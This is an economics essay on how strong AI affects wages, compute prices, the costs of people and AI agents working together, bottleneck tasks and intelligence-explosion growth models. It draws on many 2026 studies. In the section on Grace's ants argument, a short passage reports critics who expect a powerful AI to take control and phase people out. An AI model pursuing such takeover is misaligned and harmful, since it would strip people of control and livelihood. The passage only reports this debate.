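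Smith also expects that people could keep earning more. He suggests that if income per head reached $10 million a year, the rich would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor. They might pay that much if they wanted a human to do the work, or if compute were so expensive that a machine would cost as much. Otherwise they would pay a human doctor no more than the price of an equally good AI appointment. Wages in Restrepo's model stop growing for this reason, even though output continues to grow.

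When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added a preface stating more clearly that people may keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. His two examples are a shortage of compute and legal restrictions on data centres' use of energy and land, and he says both amount to limits on data centres. He describes the post as a case for some such limit, though not necessarily the hard cap that the American senator Bernie Sanders advocates. On this reading, the well-paid jobs depend partly on a policy that governments have not yet adopted.

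### Competition for land and energy

The condition matters because people and machines use some of the same resources. Smith points out that horses disappeared because their owners found better uses for urban land and for the time it took to look after them, even though the horses' food was getting cheaper. People do not need compute, but they need energy, and AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. Smith mentions two partial precedents. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

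Competition of this kind can push people out of production in two ways. More data centres lower the wage ceiling by making compute cheaper, and they also raise upkeep cost by making land and energy more expensive. If upkeep in the earlier example rises from $20 to $40 a day, the instance-hour price below which people can't live on a tester's wage rises from $4 to $8.

Smith doubts that this will happen because he thinks governments would step in, either by taxing AI's owners or by limiting AI's use of resources. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* replies that this replaces an argument about the economics of trade with a prediction that governments will not let people starve, and that the economics alone might favour giving the resources to machines. It also notes that the hopeful case requires AI to have no better use for anything people need to live,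 including living space and the resources used to grow food. A reader who defended Smith in the comments conceded much the same point by assuming that the law would reserve some energy and compute for people. Smith has since moved closer to his critics, writing in his preface that the real economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy.

His other reason is that making compute takes more than energy. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen like that, so he infers that other bottlenecks hold compute back, and people do not compete for those. People do not need a chip factory's output to survive, but a more expensive factory can still make cheaper compute if it produces enough of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance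 each year.

### How fast compute is growing

Smith's assumption is close to the truth over a few months, because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. It is a poor description over several years, because the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs that growth is slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

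The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, has grown faster than computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares 4.6-fold growth in this capacity with 2.6-fold growth in computing power. If the instance-hours of the company in the example grew 4.6-fold each year while human testing stayed at 100 hours, the human contribution would fall from 5% to about 1.1% after one year and 0.24% after two. The gap between the two growth rates is also a problem for Smith's proposed limit on data centres. The limit would slow the growth of AI labour, but better chips and more efficient models would still let each data centre run more agents.

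*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how much labour AI agents could supply, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory up to the end of 2027. This component currently limits the production of AI chips. Running day and night, the best agents on that hardware could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as eight billion workers. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimates do not account for the quality of the agents' work, and delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle.

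They also calculate that selling a fifth of this compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that by the hours a fifth of the best agents would work gives a very rough price of $9 to $90 an hour, so the $10 and $50 in the example are plausible prices for the best current models.

Whether the price falls from there depends on demand, and the evidence in 2026 favoured Smith. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use appears to be growing about tenfold. If both trends continue, access to the most capable models will become more expensive. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on figures such as the total tokens Google processes, and nobody outside the companies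 knows how large the models processing those tokens are. A glut is also possible. Li and Bye calculate that AI companies' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually, far less than their estimate of what the new hardware could earn.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices have fallen faster than for any other transformative technology. The wage ceiling falls at the same rate. At ninefold a year, a ceiling of $25 an hour would drop to $2.78 after one year and 31 cents after two. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. At 49% more performance per dollar each year, they alone would lower the ceiling to about $11 in two years. The rest of the fall would have to come from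 models that need less compute for the same work.

Compute can be scarce even as the price of older AI abilities collapses, and the two affect different people. During a shortage, the ceiling on pay may rise for someone whose work only the best models can do. It will fall quickly once a smaller model can do the work, and Epoch AI expects smaller models to catch up with today's best ones soon. So a shortage could protect human researchers at an AI company for a while, but not people who do more routine work there.

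### Paying for the machines

Compute can multiply only while someone pays for it, and some of the money comes from what workers save out of their wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine how long automation depends on these savings. They treat AI as a third input besides capital and human labour. It does the work of labour, but investors can own it and build more of it, as they can with capital. If automation lowers wages too quickly, it can reduce the savings that fund it.

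Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI income are enough to finance further automation. Until then, people's savings could matter to AI's own production, even if it no longer needed much of their labour. Further automation can bring breakaway closer even when it reduces total output, as long as it moves enough income from workers to the owners of machines.

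Building more AI always adds to the savings that support breakaway, but it lowers total labour income if AI is a close substitute for human labour and raises it if AI is a poor enough substitute. Even on a path towards full automation, average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income falls because fewer jobs need a person.

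## What it costs a machine to work with people

In the design-and-test example, an hour of human testing frees half an instance-hour, and the company pays only the wage. In practice, someone also has to brief the tester, wait for the result and check it. The time and compute this takes are the *interaction cost*. If an AI does this work, it uses up some of the compute that the tester was supposed to free. People can accept a lower wage when compute gets cheaper, but working for less doesn't reduce the interaction cost.

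### Briefing, checking and waiting

Let x be the interaction cost of one human hour, counted in instance-hours. The person now frees only H/A − x, so the company hires them when

w < p(H/A − x).

For testing, H/A is 0.5, so each hour of human work frees 0.5 instance-hours. If the AI spends 0.2 instance-hours briefing the tester and 0.4 checking the result for each of those hours, x is 0.6. The company then loses 0.1 instance-hours for every hour the tester works, so it should not hire the tester even at a wage of zero.

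| Interaction cost per human hour | AI time freed, after that cost | Wage ceiling if an instance-hour costs $50 | Improvements with 1,000 instance-hours and 100 human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $25 | 1,750 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | $20 | 1,733 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | $10 | 1,700 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | none | 1,650 |

The AI alone makes 1,667 improvements, so in the last row the testers reduce output by 17.

Checking can easily use up all the compute that a human tester frees. The AI needs half an instance-hour to run a test itself, so it saves nothing if it can check a human test only by repeating it. The company could repeat one test in five, which would take 0.1 instance-hours per human hour, but it would then miss most of the errors, and these can waste more compute in later work than the tester frees.

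The amount of compute lost to waiting depends on whether the hardware does other work in the meantime. If the AI copy that needs the result keeps its hardware idle during the hour-long test, the company loses one instance-hour, twice what the tester frees. If another copy uses the hardware, the company loses little compute, though the result still arrives later. Some equipment cannot switch so easily. Suppose an experiment ties up enough chips to run 100 copies of the AI, and the chips stand idle for six minutes while a person decides whether to continue. The company loses ten instance-hours, as much as twenty hours of human testing would free.

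Interaction cost also weakens Hendrickson's result that people keep their place when AI improves equally at everything. Suppose x is 0.1, so that each human hour adds 0.67 of an improvement. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive at both tasks, an hour of human testing replaces only 0.05 instance-hours. If the AI also briefs and checks ten times as efficiently, x falls to 0.01 and the tester still adds 0.67. But if x stays at 0.1, each human hour now reduces the company's output by 0.83 of an improvement. A better AI may write the brief faster, but the tester takes as long as before to read it and do the work. Any hardware that has to wait for the tester is idle for as long as before, and each idle hour now loses ten times as much output.

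### Grace on trading with ants

Briefing can be so difficult that no trade takes place. When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, attributes the lack of trade to the failure to communicate. Ants could do useful work in places too small for human hands, but nobody can explain a job to them or agree on a payment. Grace thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing people want and that people could simply take it if they did, is broadly wrong. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the main obstacle to trading with ants doesn't apply to them.

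Critics reply that a shared language would not protect people from an AI that has no concern for their welfare. They expect that any AI strong enough to take control would also be strong enough to gain by phasing people out. Defenders answer that AI still depends on people for everything it does, and ask how it would end that dependence. Some also question whether trade needs communication, since people and their gut bacteria benefit each other without any agreement.

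For a company that uses AI to build AI, the ability to communicate makes x finite, but not necessarily small. Suppose the AI spends one instance-hour explaining a design before a person can test it. If the person then tests for only one hour, the company would do better without that person, even though the person and the AI share a language. If the same explanation is enough for twenty hours of testing, it adds only 0.05 instance-hours of AI time per hour of testing. Long-term specialists therefore take up less of the AI's time than people who need a new briefing for every task, unless the designs change so quickly that the specialists' knowledge keeps going out of date.

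### How long Claude waits for people

Anthropic found that sessions with its AI model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes this finding from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce. The percentage refers to elapsed time, according to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so a session waits about four hours for each hour it works.

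Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees respond with "meta-work", building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring what they do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work has risen from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Interacting with agents takes people's time, and it takes more as each person manages more agents.

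The 80% figure is better evidence of delay than of wasted compute. A session waiting for a reply need not occupy a chip, so the company can use the hardware for something else. Employees may leave so many sessions waiting because it costs so little. If every idle session occupied hardware worth $50 an hour, Anthropic would have a strong reason to open fewer of them. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Pistillo and colleagues use the figure to argue about speed. They expect companies to hand the remaining human steps over to AI as those steps increasingly delay research.

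Anthropic's case also differs from the design-and-test example in who directs the work. In the example, the AI asks a person to run a test it could run itself. At Anthropic, people give the instructions, and an agent often has to wait for them to say what they want. Having another AI answer for them would save time, but the answer might be wrong.

Agents also wait when AI manages the work. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night of AI agents building 11 features for a phone app. One Claude session acted as manager and approved the plans, a new agent built each feature, and two AI reviewers checked it. The model was active for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest included running software tests, building the app and waiting for messages. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one developer's measurement, and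 about a tenth of the time may be misclassified. It also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure, which counts only waiting for people. But it suggests that a company could replace its human managers with AI and its agents might still spend much of their time waiting.

### Why people can lose a task they do better

A person's work costs more to use when it interrupts a series of tasks that AI could otherwise do straight through. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this added cost can overturn the division of labour that comparative advantage would predict.

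In their model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps to make its product. It counts costs in workers' time and uses AI for free, as it might under a flat subscription. A person can do step k by hand in time tᴹ(k). Alternatively, the person can give the step to AI, which takes time tᴬ(k) for prompting it once and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability q(k), and the person repeats the process until one does, so the expected time is tᴬ(k)/q(k). People have the comparative advantage at step k, taken on its own, when

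tᴹ(k) < tᴬ(k)/q(k).

This is the hiring rule for a single step, with every cost in human time.

The firm can also let AI do several consecutive steps, while a person checks only the result of the last one. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. For example, a data scientist might ask an AI to find data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report. Checking the report takes no longer than if the AI had only drafted it, but there are more places where the AI could have gone wrong. If a chain runs from step l to step r, its expected time is

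tᴬ(r) / [q(l) × … × q(r)].

Adding a step to a chain of steps done by an AI increases the risk of failure but adds no further check. If a person does that step instead, the chain is broken, and the person may also have to check the AI's earlier work.

Proposition 1 of the paper concerns a step k at which people have the comparative advantage, and the neighbouring steps k−1 and k+1. It holds the rest of the work fixed and allows no chain to extend beyond these three steps. By the first part, however large the human advantage at step k, the neighbouring steps can have times and success probabilities at which the cheapest arrangement gives step k to AI. The second part holds the times fixed. If the cheapest arrangement gives step k to AI at the success probabilities q(k−1), q(k) and q(k+1), it also does so when any of them is higher and none is lower.

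Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time if AI does the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If the firm decides on each step separately, people do the first two and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 units of human time. If AI does all three as a chain, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.26. The firm needs 3.9 attempts on average, but each takes only 4 units of human time, so the total is 15.6. The firm therefore gives the second step to AI, even though people can do it in about half the time they would need to get that step alone from AI.

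People lose the second step because of the first, which takes them a long time to do or check but which AI nearly always gets right. The firm saves that time only if it leaves the result unchecked, which requires letting AI continue into the second step. Without the first step, an AI chain of the other two would take 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 if a person did the second step by hand, so the person would keep it. When AI improves at one task, people can therefore lose the task before or after it, even if AI hasn't improved at that one.

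The result depends on cheap retries. If the units are minutes and a worker earns a dollar a minute, the chain saves about $20 of human work. It takes 3.9 attempts, so it is worthwhile if each attempt uses less than roughly $5 of compute. That buys six minutes of AI work at $50 per instance-hour, or half an hour at $10. Cheaper compute therefore lowers the wage ceiling on each task and makes longer chains affordable.

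The order of the work matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider a process with two easier steps and two steps as hard as the second one above. Each easier step takes 8 units by hand, while an AI attempt takes 6 and has a 70% chance of success. If easy and hard steps alternate, people do all four in 28 units. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI does them as a chain and the total falls to 24.2. People are therefore safer in work where the tasks AI does badly are spread throughout the process.

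There is some evidence that firms already work this way. AI is more likely to do a step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps than to do a similar step in other workflows. Demirer and colleagues used a language model to order the tasks within occupations, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had ordered. The pattern could have other causes, such as a software product that covers several neighbouring steps.

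In this model, a person does the last check in every chain, so Proposition 1 explains how the human share of the work can shrink but not how it could reach zero. If AI could do the last check too, the model would include no human time, and whether human labour was still used would again depend on the price of compute.

### Why the last errors can keep people employed

The cost of making AI accurate, by contrast, can favour keeping human labour. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that automating only part of a task is often cheapest in the long run. More data, more training and larger models improve AI with diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy. A firm stops improving its AI when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the rest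 of the task.

As a simplified example, suppose a task takes people 1,000 hours a year at $40 an hour, and an AI that gets 90% of cases right leaves them with a tenth of that work.

| Accuracy | Yearly cost of the AI | Human work left | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 10 share the AI | Total per firm if 1,000 share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
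| 90% | $5,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 | $4,005 |
| 99% | $20,000 | $400 | $20,400 | $2,400 | $420 |
| 99.9% | $80,000 | $40 | $80,040 | $8,040 | $120 |

A single firm does best with 90% accuracy and a hundred hours of human work a year. If ten firms share the cost, 99% accuracy is cheapest and each firm needs ten hours. If a thousand share it, each needs only one hour.

Li and colleagues estimated these effects for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They studied 420 tasks in 263 American occupations and surveyed 3,778 experts, partly to learn how accurate an AI would have to be at each task. Firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings would come from partial automation. AI takes over a larger share of simple tasks with few parts. When one system serves the whole economy,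 far more automation becomes worthwhile, and it usually leaves people only a small part of each task.

AI developers are closer to the right-hand side of the table than most firms. When they train a general model to write better code, they can use it throughout their own research and also sell it to millions of customers. But they can't spread the cost of solving rare problems over many uses. Falling costs have the same effect as sharing. If the AI became ten times cheaper to develop, a single firm would face the same totals as one of the ten that share it. So partial automation lasts only where the cost of accuracy stays high relative to wages.

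Leaving the last 1% of cases to a person saves money only if the AI can identify those cases. If a person has to check every case to find the errors, most of the labour saving disappears.

Chaining is more likely to push people out where AI does the neighbouring steps reliably, failures are easy to see at the end and another attempt is cheap. One example is writing code for a small experiment, running it and summarising the results. People are more likely to keep part of the work where errors are expensive to eliminate and the AI can hand them doubtful cases with little explanation. They also have a better chance of staying where a failed attempt is very expensive, as with a training run that occupies a whole data centre for months, which a company can't keep repeating until it works.

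### What it costs AIs to work with each other

A company that stops using people still has to coordinate its machines. If another AI does the tester's work, someone has to brief it and check its results too. Let y be the compute that this takes for the work a person does in an hour. The company saves y if it hires the person, so the hiring rule becomes

w < p(H/A + y − x).

With x at 0.6, the tester had negative value. If y is 0.2, the right-hand side is a tenth of the price of an instance-hour, so the company can pay up to $5 an hour when an instance-hour costs $50. The result depends on how much harder it is to work with a person than with another machine.

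Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's new institute, that AI will transform the economy when agents become good enough at coordinating, not just more skilled. In a summary of the essay, Imas writes that a single AI agent is the wrong thing to study, because production takes place in organisations that compete with each other. The essay therefore separates competence (skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics) from the ability of agents to work together. AI could far exceed people in one without the other, and the essay calls it superintelligence only when it exceeds them in both.

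If AI agents become highly competent before they learn to coordinate well, an AI company might still need people to divide up the work and settle conflicts between agents, even though the agents were better at every individual task. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence*, this kind of job keeps people employed. If agents later learned to coordinate well, y would fall and this reason to employ people would weaken. The economist Ronald Coase theorised that a firm stops growing when organising more work internally costs more than buying it from others. Imas suggests that such agents could also remove this limit, making possible much larger firms made up mostly of AIs. He expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before they appear in employment or the structure of markets.

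One company's records suggest that coordination among current agents uses a lot of compute. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that in one week of November, 57% of the company's Claude use, measured in weighted tokens, went on turns that began with a message from another agent. About 20% went on turns started by people. The median turn started by an agent's message followed about 500,000 tokens of earlier material, which helps explain the heavy use. The 57% includes more than coordination, since an agent may do useful work in response to a message.

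The company's agents now get machine capacity from a lock, a simple program that controls access, instead of asking another agent for it. It is too early to know how much this saves. But a company can replace many exchanges between agents with ordinary software, whereas part of the cost of working with people comes from the time they need to read, decide and reply.

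## How a few human tasks can limit automated research

In the design-and-test example, people run tests because their disadvantage relative to the AI is smaller in testing than in design. The AI could run every test with enough compute, so the price of compute limits what a tester can earn. That limit disappears when the AI cannot do the task at all, because no amount of compute will replace the person. A *bottleneck task* is one that the process cannot do without, even with more of every other input.

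When the AI can design improvements but cannot test them, 100 hours of human testing limit the company to 100 improvements. Designing them takes only 10 of the company's 1,000 instance-hours, so the other 990 add nothing. Each further hour of human testing would add one improvement. If the AI then learns to run two tests an hour, output rises to 1,667 improvements even without people.

Testers can earn much less after the change. Suppose an improvement is worth $1,000 and an instance-hour costs $50. While only people can test, the company will pay up to $995 for an hour of testing, because the design being tested costs $5 in compute. Once the AI can test too, the company will pay at most $25.

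### The speed formula

A simple formula shows how much a small amount of human work can slow down a fast process. Let s be the share of the work left to people, measured by the time it took before automation. Machines do the rest k times as fast. If the steps follow one another and people work at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly run in parallel.

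| Share left to people | Machines 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

If machines work a hundred times as fast as people, research speeds up about 9 times when people keep a tenth of the work and about 50 times when they keep a hundredth. It speeds up 100 times only if people keep none. When people keep a tenth, even faster machines would hardly help, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/s, where s is the share of the work people keep, and so is always less than 10 times.

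Any step that doesn't get faster limits research in the same way, whether or not a person does it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of training runs, which can take three months or more. If developing a new model takes a year, including a three-month training run that can't be shortened, development can become at most four times as fast, even with no people involved. Slow progress would therefore be poor evidence that research still needed human labour. A long training run can even make it easier to keep using human labour, since people can work alongside it for three months without delaying anything. Chan and colleagues mention ways around the delay, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training, but think it is unclear how much these can help.

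### Poor substitutes and the last human tasks

The speed formula assumes that people do their part no faster than before. A laboratory might speed up that part by moving staff from automated tasks to the remaining ones. It might also use machines more to reduce the work people need to do, for example by running more simulations so that fewer results need human judgement.

Economists describe such trade-offs with the *CES function*, short for constant elasticity of substitution. If r is the amount done of each task, total research output R is

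R = (average of r^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. Suppose machines do half the tasks at a level of 100 and people do the other half at a level of 1. If σ is infinite, the tasks are perfect substitutes and output is the ordinary average, 50.5. If σ is 0.5, output is only 1.98. If σ is zero, output is 1, the level of the scarcest task. Whenever σ is below one, the tasks are poor substitutes and the scarce ones limit total output.

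The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of this kind for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. As machines improve, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that have not improved, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends mainly on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Labour can keep a substantial share of income as automation spreads, because people do fewer tasks but each becomes more valuable.

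Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this model to AI research, with compute in place of other machinery. Even with unlimited AI labour, people limit research output to

s^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what they produced alone, where s is now the share of tasks that only people can do. The limit depends heavily on σ.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Limit if σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's value |
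|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | about 2,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

When σ is zero, the limit is the same as in the speed formula. When σ is higher, research may speed up several hundredfold even if people still do a tenth of the tasks. But speedups this large also require that everyone can move to the remaining tasks and be as useful there as those who already do them. That is plausible for checking data, but much less so for work that depends on the judgement of a few senior researchers.

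The model also shows why the last human tasks are the best paid and carry the strongest incentive to automate. The next table sets σ to 0.5 and gives AI labour as a multiple of what the whole human staff supplies. Before AI, output is 1, and each further unit of human labour adds 1 to output.

| AI labour | Output if people keep 10% of tasks | Added by a further unit of human labour | Output if people keep 5% | Output with full automation |
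|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.2 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 55 | 31 | 87 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 86 | 294 | 1,001 |

When AI supplies little labour, human work is worth about what it was before AI, and automating more tasks gains almost nothing because it would only spread the same compute over more tasks. When AI supplies a thousand times as much labour as the human staff, a person's work is worth 86 times what it was before AI. But automating half of the remaining tasks would triple output, and automating all of them would raise it almost elevenfold. After full automation, an extra unit of human labour would add only as much as it did before AI. The employer therefore gains most by automating the tasks that give people the most bargaining power.

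### Whether an intelligence explosion needs full automation

Good expected machines to take over design completely and then improve very quickly. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without bound even though people always keep some tasks, because their share keeps shrinking. With σ at 0.61, the limit set by their tasks doubles each time the human share falls by about 24%, for example from 10% to 7.6%.

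Tadepalli holds physical compute and the number of researchers fixed, and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research labour it supplies from the same compute on those tasks. More efficiency alone leads to ever more AI labour waiting for people, while more capability alone spreads the same compute across more tasks. An explosion requires both of these returns to exceed one:

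efficiency return = λη/β, and capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β).

A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ%. The obstacles enter through β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. A return above one means that each doubling of research effort produces more than enough progress to double it again.

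To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of software and research tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the length at which AI succeeds half of the time. This length has doubled every four to seven months. The central estimates are 3.45 for the capability return and 1.07 for the efficiency return, but both ranges extend well below one. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that allow for this uncertainty. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the tasks reserved for people may matter less than how much work each chip can do.

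The result depends on the model's assumption that each improvement in AI shrinks the human share by a constant proportion, even when only the hardest tasks remain. If 1% of tasks could never be automated, the limit on output would stop rising and the explosion would end. METR's tasks cannot rule this out, because they are all tasks that someone could set and time.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if people did drop out of the research. They estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. Using an earlier study's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after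 about a year and a half.

That calculation holds only if research is fully automated and there is no other bottleneck. By the speed formula, research could not become ten times faster if people still did even a tenth of the work at their present pace. The returns were also estimated from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation. They cite a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of software and hardware research causes an explosion despite such tasks, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain.

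Full automation might also fail to cause an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Good's machines could design better machines and still make slower and slower progress, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. They estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without more compute or people. On past data, making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by one point. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so a one-point gain must make research at least 15% more productive to sustain the acceleration. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain has made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

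They also expect short "growth spurts". Suppose an AI system needs two processes, each using half of the total compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much that one improves, the total compute needed can fall by no more than half. AI might improve easily tested software very quickly, but progress would slow once the rest of the system used most of the compute.

### Models in which automated science does not explode

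Restrepo also applies his model to science. As in production, AI eventually does some of every necessary task, and the human contribution becomes negligible. Knowledge Z then grows according to

growth rate of Z = (growth rate of compute)/β,

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Output benefits twice, from more compute and from better knowledge, so it grows at (1 + 1/β) times the rate of compute. If β is 2 and compute doubles every year, knowledge doubles every two years and output every eight months.

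Growth in this model is fast but steady, because Restrepo assumes compute grows at a constant exponential rate. Scientific progress makes the economy more productive without making compute grow faster. The compute needed for each task also settles at a fixed level, which rules out the efficiency gains that drive the explosion in Tadepalli's model. The two results are compatible if AI research makes AI more efficient until it reaches physical limits. Restrepo's model describes the economy after that point, so it is only weak evidence against a temporary explosion before then.

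The smallest estimated effect on research comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. It models the American economy up to 2030, with σ at 0.5. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Research receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so it also gets 32% more resources. If that increase lasted, it would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger.

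The effect is small partly because AI in this model automates only cognitive tasks, so physical tasks still limit research, and partly because a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. But the model covers research in the whole economy, where a new drug or material may need years of physical work, while AI research is mostly done on computers. New ideas in the model also don't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues instead choose the path of AI progress for each scenario, and they call their innovation effects a likely lower bound. They also note that estimates of σ range from below one to above one. If σ were above one, human tasks would not be a bottleneck, because machines could make up for any missing human task by doing more of the others.

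### Experiments as a second bottleneck

AI research needs compute for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Testing a new training method, for example, requires training a model with it. If laboratories run short of compute for experiments, additional researchers, human or AI, will mostly produce ideas that nobody can test. Tadepalli's model does not include this constraint.

The main question is how far better thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher may get the same answer from one small experiment that a careless one gets from ten. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it at close to full size. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and research compute. A software-driven intelligence explosion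 is possible if σ is above one. If σ is below one, it could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. They compare compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. In the first version, σ is 2.58, so when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per employee. This suggests that companies easily replace labour with compute.

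The second version counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company can afford, and it gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions differ because there are two possible explanations for why companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Calculations became much cheaper relative to staff, so companies may have switched to the cheaper input. But leading models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, so companies may have paid more because they had no alternative.

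The 27 observations are too few to settle this. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that if this ratio changed much over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The assumed ratio implies 25% for research and 75% for training, though the categories may differ. They propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

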